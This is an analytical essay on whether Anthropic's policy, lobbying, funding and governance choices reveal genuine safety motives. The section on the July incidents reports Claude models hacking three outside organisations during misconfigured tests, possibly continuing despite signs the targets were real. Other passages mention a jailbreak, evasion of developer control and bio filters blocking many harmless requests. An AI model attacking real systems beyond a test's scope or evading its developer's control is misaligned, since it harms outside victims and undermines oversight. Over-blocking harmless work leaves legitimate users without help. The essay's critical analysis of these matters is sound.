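### When a cost reveals a motive

Amodei's defence relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a company's motives because a company without those motives wouldn't do it. If the act has a cost C and a commercial benefit B, and the company values the added safety at S, then a company that cares only about profit acts when B is greater than C, while one that also cares about safety acts when B + S is greater than C. The act distinguishes the two companies only if C is larger than B and smaller than B + S.

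Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter filter loses a company $50 million in sales and saves it $20 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. A company interested only in profit wouldn't install the filter, but one that valued the added safety at more than $30 million would. If the filter saved $60 million instead, both companies would install it, so an outsider couldn't infer either company's motive from the $50 million in lost sales.

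The relevant costs are those the company expected when it decided, because a gamble that ended up costing little may have looked ruinous beforehand. It also matters whether the company had a choice. And a company may make a real sacrifice for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, such as patriotism or concern for civil liberties.

### State laws

Anthropic's record on state law began with an ambiguous position on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. That July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected to penalizing companies for poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and to creating a state agency for frontier models. It instead wanted companies to be liable for disasters, with courts considering how good their safety plans had been. Legislators made many of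 the changes. In August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* cites this episode, along with Anthropic's lobbying on European rules and New York's RAISE Act, as evidence that the company systematically tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules. The letters support the claim that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill, but not that it tried to kill it, since the company ended up mildly in favour while OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposed.

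A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* says the bill would require large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. It was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, though he doesn't say what it would have added.

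Anthropic faced a political backlash. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that David Sacks of the White House called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman defended it, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. But Anthropic was worried enough for Amodei to publish a statement describing a good conversation with President Trump and pointing out that the company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats.

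Complying with SB 53 probably took Anthropic little extra work, because it already published a safety framework and long reports on its models. The law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic was using regulation to hurt start-ups. A company without safety motives might still have supported the bill to burden less prepared rivals, but OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks, and neither took the political risk of endorsing it. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore fairly good evidence that it wanted the law for its own sake.

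Anthropic was less helpful in New York. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law that December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. As in California, Anthropic supported a disclosure law after objecting to a stronger bill.

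In the same month as Clark's complaint, Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He objected that states would lose the power to act while Washington still had no plan, which left room for Congress to override the states once it had one.

### The leaked federal bill

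The draft bill of 2026 was such a plan. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that fraud using AI, for example, would not count. Under the bill, no other federal agency could suspend a model.

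Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each frontier company periodically. The companies could choose and pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

In return, Congress would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and reports of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz said this would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic had just made this offer when Amodei put one of those two laws first on his list of achievements.

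Calvin objected even more strongly to language that seemed designed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. Only the federal government could still suspend one, and he thought it could rarely use that power. The agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would give the agency's view no special weight and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

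Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder to the draft. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He liked its provisions on continuous auditing and access to information, but thought its rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He was also surprised that the government wouldn't license the auditors, because unlicensed auditors might compete by offering companies the cheapest and least troublesome inspection.

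Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas from the company's June policy framework into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints his answer. He said that the thresholds came from California law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a substantial power, but not one so high that nobody could ever use the power. He promised to rewrite the clauses on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

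Anthropic's draft borrows California's threshold but uses it for a different purpose, which makes the borrowing less reassuring. SB 53 uses the threshold mainly to decide which dangers companies have to plan for and report, while the draft would use it to decide when the government could stop a model. By then, it may be too late to wait for proof. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July would not have met the threshold. He credits the draft with letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which he thinks would have been politically impossible before that incident.

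Anthropic's recent experience explains some of its caution. In June, the White House used export controls to force two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for nearly three weeks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable that amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could easily find the same weaknesses. A company that had just lost its best products this way had good reason to want a judge involved. Bullock also acknowledged that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers against it.

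But any AI company would like protection from sudden shutdowns and differing state laws, so most of the draft does not count as a costly signal. Anthropic had also said in its June framework that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. But Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework.

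The timing made this worse, because Anthropic was offering a compromise designed for the politics of June. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes members of both parties calling for new rules in September. They included Ted Cruz, the Republican who oversees the Senate committee responsible for the Commerce Department.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei moved a long way towards his critics. According to Diario TI's summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants regulators to be able to block any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Representative Greg Casar replies in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for humans to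 control.

Publishing an essay commits Anthropic to less than proposing a bill does, so the next text its lobbyists give to Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants. The lobbyists are well funded. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it spent at least $90,000 over the past year lobbying in California for policies that favour building data centres.

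The same doubt applies to the June essay on Amodei's list, in which he asked for the government to have the power to block releases. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks responded in August by accusing him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a comparison to America's unpopular driver-licensing offices. Amodei did face political hostility for that position. But four months later, his company circulated a version of the same power that would have been very difficult to use.

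### The clash with the Department of Defense

The dispute of February 2026 is probably the strongest item on Amodei's list. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then announced that the whole federal government would stop using the company's products, according to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need*.

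The contract was small, with a ceiling of $200 million, about 0.05% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time. The threats were much larger. Mint's *Anthropic’s boss apologises for bashing Pentagon* reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he would stop any company that worked with the Pentagon from having any relationship with Anthropic. On 4 March, the department made Anthropic the first American company to be labelled a supply-chain risk. The official order was narrower than Hegseth's threat, and Amodei said it would affect "a small fraction of our business". Anthropic challenged the order, and the blogger Dubach mentions a federal injunction in the case that March.

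Amodei's estimate in March is consistent with his claim in October that the dispute could have seriously damaged the company. In March he was describing an order whose terms he knew, whereas Anthropic had to decide in February without knowing how far the administration would go.

Part of the damage to Anthropic was accidental. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, writes that the White House was trying to calm the dispute until somebody leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. The department announced its designation hours later, and Amodei apologised. His refusal to change the contract is evidence about his principles, but the memo mostly shows that he wrote carelessly.

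Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Supporters chalked messages of encouragement outside its headquarters, and Nonzero says Amodei became a hero to much of the safety community. In February, it would have been hard to predict that this goodwill would be worth the risk. OpenAI faced a similar choice and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #158*, hurried to sign its own contract with the department that Friday. Its decision is useful evidence of what a company less committed to these restrictions would have done.

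The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic will accept serious commercial risk for a principle. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would handle catastrophic risk, because opposition to mass surveillance is mainly a civil liberties concern. Anthropic had otherwise been eager for government work. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026), it had offered two Claude products to all three branches of government for $1.

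### Biological filters

Anthropic's biological filters are better evidence about catastrophe. Dangerous requests are so rare that a filter that misses very few of them has to block many harmless ones. If 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, a loose filter might catch 90 of them and block 1,000 harmless ones, while a strict filter might catch 99 and block 20,000. The strict filter would stop nine more dangerous requests but also block 19,000 more harmless ones.

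Those numbers are invented, but Amodei describes this trade-off. He says biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is, and that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to their own looser rules. He also says the company's trials produced worrying results, and that it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons.

Strict filters also protect Anthropic from lawsuits and from the disgrace of having helped a terrorist, and any large AI company would want some of that protection. But if Amodei is right about the competition, other companies face the same legal danger and have decided that a looser filter makes business sense, so Anthropic's extra strictness is hard to explain without a concern for safety. Outsiders could test his account by sending the same harmless biology questions to several companies' models and comparing how often each refuses.

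### China

Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to refuse sales to companies under Chinese control, including those operating from third countries, and that as far as he knows it is still the only one. He gives no figure for the lost business. The policy makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation), but he says distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, which would mean the policy lost the company more money than it earned.

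Amodei's support for export controls is more ambiguous. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reports that it puts him at odds with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Straining that partnership is a risk for Anthropic, but the controls also limit its Chinese competitors. By July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model, one that users can download and run themselves, rivalled Anthropic's. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of lobbying to cripple such competitors, and that Amodei denied it.

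The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* calls Anthropic a lobbying firm with a technology branch. Its evidence includes a paper from May in which Anthropic used the dangers of Mythos Preview to argue for tighter export controls and faster government adoption of American AI, both of which would help Anthropic's business.

Even a sincere China policy may not reveal much about safety. Amodei says he wants to keep AI from the Chinese military and let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a strong position. Someone who thinks competition with China is a major reason AI is being developed dangerously fast could believe him and still put the policy on Calvin's list.

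### The July incidents and the letter to Congress

Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model hacked three organisations in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The faulty tests dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

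Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later walked the letter back.

A badly configured test explains how the models could reach real computers, but not what they did there. The configuration was most of the problem if a model had every reason to believe that its targets belonged to the exercise, but the model's behaviour was also part of the problem if it saw signs that they were real and continued. In the letter, Anthropic gave legislators the explanation that made its product look safer while they were deciding whether to regulate it.

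The disclosure does Anthropic some credit, but it isn't strong evidence of good faith, because the victims might have traced the attacks themselves and companies usually suffer more when someone else exposes them than when they confess. Searching 141,000 test runs for problems is somewhat better evidence, although any AI company had reason to check after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Sacrifices and constraints

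Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list came at a substantial cost, and he doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks that in several cases, which he doesn't identify, other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Readers who trust his judgement have reason to give the list as a whole a little less weight than its stated costs suggest.

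Amodei concedes that people could imagine an ulterior motive for each decision. Nine separate ulterior motives would be a strange coincidence, which strengthens his argument. But one motive could explain several of the decisions. A reputation for safety attracts employees and customers, so a company could support SB 53, publish long risk reports and resist the Pentagon partly to protect that reputation. That motive explains the biological filters less well, because they drive away scientists who would otherwise be customers.

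Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but they are mostly counting different things. The best items on Amodei's list are sacrifices that Anthropic chose and can stop making. Calvin's complaints about the RSP, the compliance framework and the draft bill concern limits that would bind the company even when it no longer wanted to make such sacrifices. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded from the draft bill that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at short notice. That fear is understandable after the events of February and June, but it also led Anthropic to propose a law under which the public would have to rely heavily on the company's own willingness to stop.

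## Money from the Gulf states, big technology companies and the stock market

Whether Anthropic could stop if it wanted to depends partly on money. The company has raised more than $200 billion since 2023, about half of it in November 2026. Its largest outside shareholders have almost no formal power over it, but they sell it the computing power it runs on.

### Who paid, and what they got

Investors in Anthropic's first funding rounds included people worried about AI risk, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. From 2023 the company needed far more money than they could supply. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and promised up to $20 billion more. Google invested $2 billion in 2023, later added $10 billion, and promised up to $30 billion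 more.

Both companies invested through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Their notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the listing price of $83, each dollar invested at the lower conversion price was worth about $40 in stock.

The shares they receive are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. They become ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* says that converting all of Amazon's notes would give it 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive an ownership cap.

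| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed led |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ led; the state funds of Singapore (GIC) and Qatar took part |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue led; MGX of Abu Dhabi was among the co-leaders |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks reportedly put in $2 billion each |
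| November 2026 | $93.5 billion publicly, $26 billion privately | About $1.5 trillion, counting stock options | One vote a share for public buyers, none for the private ones |

Several technology companies linked their investments to Anthropic's purchases. When Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion in November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock, but only as Anthropic received and began using AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to rent it. AMD's condition is the most relevant to safety, because if Anthropic slowed its expansion, it would also receive AMD's money more slowly.

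### The listing

Reports of the November listing give different totals depending on which share sales they include. Anthropic and its founders first sold 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion. The banks managing the sale then bought another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought a combined $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price.

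About $2 billion of the combined $119.5 billion went to the seven founders, who sold 23.6 million of their own shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards sums they had already promised. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion sooner and without further conditions, but can call on that much less from the two companies later.

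The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, according to Business Standard. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second.

### The Gulf memo

In March 2024, as the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. A company linked to Mubadala, a state fund in Abu Dhabi, was the largest buyer, paying about $500 million. That money went to the FTX estate, so Anthropic had not yet raised capital from a Gulf government, but it evidently did not object to every Gulf government as an owner.

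On 21 July 2025, WIRED published extracts from a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wanted the investment to be purely financial. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because governments that controlled the clusters could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

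Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy, and answered that a company can want a rule for everybody and still decline to follow it alone once its competitors have ignored it. Anthropic gave much the same reason seven months later for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

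Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in the September 2025 round, which came six weeks after the leak. The authority invested again in February 2026, alongside MGX. Asianet Newsable notes that the prospectus doesn't individually name technology firms, venture funds or asset managers that own less than 5% and sold nothing in the listing, so the sizes of these stakes are hard to establish.

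The first objection, which Amodei conceded, is that the investment makes authoritarian governments richer. This has since become more serious, because Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between the September 2025 round and the listing. An early stake grew by less, since the company kept issuing new shares.

A second objection is that Anthropic refuses to sell its models to Chinese-controlled companies while selling shares to authoritarian states. The usual reply is that a shareholder gets money, while a customer gets the technology. That difference justifies treating the two kinds of sale differently, but it is less reassuring over time because a government can spend its profits from the shares on chips.

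Anthropic also probably didn't need the money. Early reports said it was trying to raise $5 billion in its September 2025 round. Demand pushed the target to $10 billion, and it raised $13 billion, so it could probably have raised the original $5 billion without Qatar. Amodei couldn't have been sure of that in July, and he was also thinking about future rounds, but those rounds and the listing attracted enormous demand too. His argument that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker now than when he made it.

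The objection most relevant to safety is that a Gulf fund might demand something in return for its next investment. Amodei raised this himself in the memo. He wrote that the prospect of further investment could give the funds some soft power, and he worried that the largest sums might come only with conditions. He proposed to find out how much the funds would invest without conditions, then refuse any further demands. That could work, but it depends on the company's leaders refusing money when they most want it.

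### Pressure from investors who can't vote

The best-known example of this kind of pressure is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, five days after the board dismissed him as chief executive. By then, two of the three directors who had dismissed him had resigned, although the board had no duty to increase profits and investors had no power to overrule it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company.

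He had good legal reasons for saying so, but the campaign at OpenAI didn't rely on legal power. Investors and suppliers could put pressure on Anthropic in three main ways.

**Computing power.** Anthropic has made roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It orders capacity well before it expects to use it, so it has to keep paying even if it decides to hold a model back. Suppliers also have contractual rights covering when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

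Anthropic's suppliers might not all oppose a slowdown. If Anthropic slowed down, Amazon would lose both as a seller of computing power and as a shareholder. Google would lose in the same two ways, but it also builds its own frontier models and might welcome a pause by a competitor.

A company that will soon need to raise more money has to show potential investors that it is growing. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments to suppliers falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That is about 87% of a year's revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion, and it excludes staff and other costs.

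The listing has eased this pressure for now. Even with no revenue, the $117 billion Anthropic raised would cover those twelve months of commitments and leave about $46 billion. The company can therefore withstand a delay of several months more easily than ever before, so its six-week postponement of pretraining looks like a smaller sacrifice. But the full $900 billion in commitments is nearly eight times what it raised, and it will need very large revenues or new investors to pay the rest.

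By the time it signed most of these contracts, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for a pause. If the promise had still applied, Anthropic would have had to consider whether it could keep paying for capacity while its best model stayed unreleased.

A fall in Anthropic's share price makes later share sales raise less and makes it easier for rivals to recruit employees, whose shares are worth less, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* says the listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. Equity gave OpenAI's employees a reason to want Altman back, and it could give Anthropic's employees a reason to oppose a long pause.

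The share price also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing and a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. Executives who follow the share price would find it hard to tell from it what investors thought of any particular safety decision.

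Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that Anthropic already tells investors what they want to hear. In The National, he accuses its leaders of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". He urged people to think twice before buying shares. His appeal seems to have deterred few investors, since orders reportedly came to almost seven times the shares on offer.

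Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. The warning gives the company some protection because investors can't easily claim that a safety delay surprised them, though they can still sell their shares.

So far these investors have had little reason to object. In the announcement of the May 2026 round, which GIC (2026) republished, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised how Anthropic's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum" reinforced one another. An investor can sincerely support a safety mission that helps sales, but it is much harder to predict how the same investor would react if the mission meant giving up a year's growth.

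### Whether the Trust could resist

Investors have little formal control over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because its trustees have no stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board carries an additional approval requirement. This could matter a lot in a dispute, because without that seat the Trust would have three directors, the same number as the rest of the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

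The trustees also can't order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could elect directors who were willing to pause, but those directors would inherit the $900 billion of commitments. The Trust can protect directors from being voted out for losing money, but it can't supply the money or make Amazon renegotiate.

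Critics have long worried more that a supermajority of stockholders can change or abolish the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the listing, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) describes an academic paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but points to the same weakness.

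According to an automated summary on Longterm Wiki, one way to change the Trust required 85% of the voting power under the charter in force before the listing. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, so that figure may be out of date.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote changes who could use such a power. Selling more shares doesn't dilute their vote, and they own ordinary shares as well. If the rule for changing the Trust still requires a supermajority and counts the founders' vote, outside investors can't reach that supermajority alone. The founders could reach 85% with about 70% of the ordinary votes. The Trust would then be fairly safe from investors acting against the founders, but much less safe if both groups wanted to remove it.

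A split among the founders would be another danger. They decide by majority how to cast their special vote. If there is no majority, that vote generally follows the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to the prospectus. If the founders seriously disagreed about safety, ordinary shareholders could therefore decide matters the founders normally control, including three board seats.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow any attempt to replace the board, whether by a hostile buyer or by shareholders who thought the directors reckless.

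### Money flowing back to safety groups

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their share counts in the prospectus, as reproduced by Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price, so the pledge comes to about $113 billion. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces their financial interest in Anthropic's success but does not remove it.

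Despite their pledge, the founders keep their shares, and the votes attached to them, until they donate them. A higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they support, so even a founder who doesn't care about personal wealth could feel pressure to keep the price up. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that employees had also pledged shares worth billions, and that the company would match their donations.

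The 5% stock contribution on Amodei's list of costly decisions is separate. If that means 5% of all outstanding shares, the contribution was worth about $55 billion at the offer price. The influence the money brings depends heavily on who chooses the recipients.

Estimates of how much safety organisations depend on Anthropic vary with which funding is counted. For example, a hypothetical non-profit with a budget of $10 million might get $2 million from Anthropic employees, $5 million from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in the company, and $3 million from people with no connection to it. Its dependence on Anthropic would be 20% of its budget if only employees' gifts were counted, and 70% if the foundation's money were included.

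The higher figure could exaggerate the problem. Dustin Moskovitz, who has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, made his fortune at Facebook and would still be very rich if Anthropic failed. A grant from him could create a conflict of interest, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price the way an employee's donation might. A useful estimate would separate money that would disappear if Anthropic collapsed from money from donors who merely own some of its stock.

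AI safety organisations could come to depend on money from Anthropic far more than they have so far. If the founders gave 1% of their pledged shares to AI safety each year, that would be about $1.1 billion at the offer price, probably more than philanthropists have ever given the field in one year. Organisations would rely on this money to hire staff and start projects. Even if donors asked for nothing in return, the managers of these organisations would know that a rule forcing Anthropic to stop for two years might also cut their budgets.

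A group can limit this by refusing some of the money, as METR did for its October assessment of Anthropic. But METR's independence also depends on the source of its other funding, which will be harder to keep separate from Anthropic as more of the field's donors owe their wealth to the company.

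## Recruitment, and the testimony of those who joined, stayed or left

People from AI safety groups were going to work at Anthropic before its wealth began to reach those groups. Some, including Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, came from funders. Others could find the company through the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which released two podcast interviews with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah in August 2021, the company's first year. One was about working at top AI labs without an undergraduate degree.

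Critics objected more to 80,000 Hours' job board. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained that the board described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, even though some were for product engineering or IT support and helped AI companies grow commercially. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged because the advert now looked more focused on capabilities than it had originally. It later removed a prompt engineering job too. Another forum writer wanted the board to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether and thought it shouldn't list Anthropic jobs either, though they found the case against Anthropic less clear.

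80,000 Hours is now more selective about these companies on its job board. When Ellen complained, it described Anthropic there as "an AI safety and research company". In November 2026, it called Anthropic a "frontier AI research and product company" and listed only its safety, policy and security jobs. That still left 39 jobs, compared with 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no employer had a higher stated count.

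Mikhail Samin thinks Anthropic recruits much as OpenAI once did. In *Anthropic employees*, a forum post urging staff not to defer to Dario Amodei on politics, he writes that OpenAI's non-profit structure used to attract talented people, and that Anthropic now attracts them by talking about safety. He says dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but he gives no source for the number. If he is right, his claim weakens the defence that Anthropic's recruits would otherwise have strengthened a rival.

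### Advice by role

The main guide to the decision is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which draws on three surveys of people the organisation considers experts. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and disclosed that its models had hacked outsiders. In October 2026 the organisation released a podcast episode by Rob Wiblin titled *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, so the guide may be due for another revision.

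80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded. It still discourages people from taking most jobs at frontier AI companies.

80,000 Hours thinks that some safety research and security jobs are probably among the most valuable anywhere for people who suit them, partly because they give access to frontier models. It accepts that alignment research can also speed up AI, but guesses that much of this research still lowers risk on balance. Samin advises working on alignment at Anthropic "if you must", and says he has no strong view about it.

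In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum writer always answers "No" to engineers considering a frontier lab. The writer argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable and that none is on track to solve the hard safety problems.

These advisers differ partly over whether one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. Carlsmith accepts that an employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the organisation already does. But he thinks the employee's own work can sometimes outweigh this, and gives the safety research of Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic as examples of work he considers right to do.

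80,000 Hours advises people to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI, unless they trust a company's leaders and structures enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. In 2024 it considered scaling up base models the most harmful kind of such work, and work after pretraining less harmful. That distinction has held up poorly. When Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, he asked researchers to think hardest about a reinforcement learning run, which comes after pretraining.

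Samin says nobody should do capabilities work at Anthropic. A commenter who replied to him thinks such work is probably somewhat good for the world, but could imagine coming to see it as harmful. The commenter thinks it is the best choice only for someone far better suited to it than to safety research or other useful jobs, which implies that most people with similar views should do something else.

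The commenter thought the underlying disagreement was about whether moderately more effort on ordinary safety methods would reduce risk much. Samin expects it wouldn't. He also replied that whether these jobs do good is irrelevant if the company has misled people into taking them.

Another reader made a rough numerical case for helping Anthropic. By their estimate, the world spends about $200 billion on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on AI safety, so adding $10 billion to the first and $0.9 billion to the second would increase capabilities spending by 5% and multiply safety spending by ten. The reader gave no source for these figures, and the argument works only if Anthropic spends at least that large a share on safety. A third reader objected that more money can't produce progress on alignment quickly, because each insight depends on earlier ones, and alignment researchers have yet to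 produce a breakthrough the whole field recognises.

80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but warns that they are helping a company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. It is much less positive about communications jobs, which it thinks help only if the company deserves to succeed. One commenter thinks all employees have a duty to speak up if their leaders argue against regulation. This matters because Anthropic staff had to write and defend the draft federal bill of October 2026.

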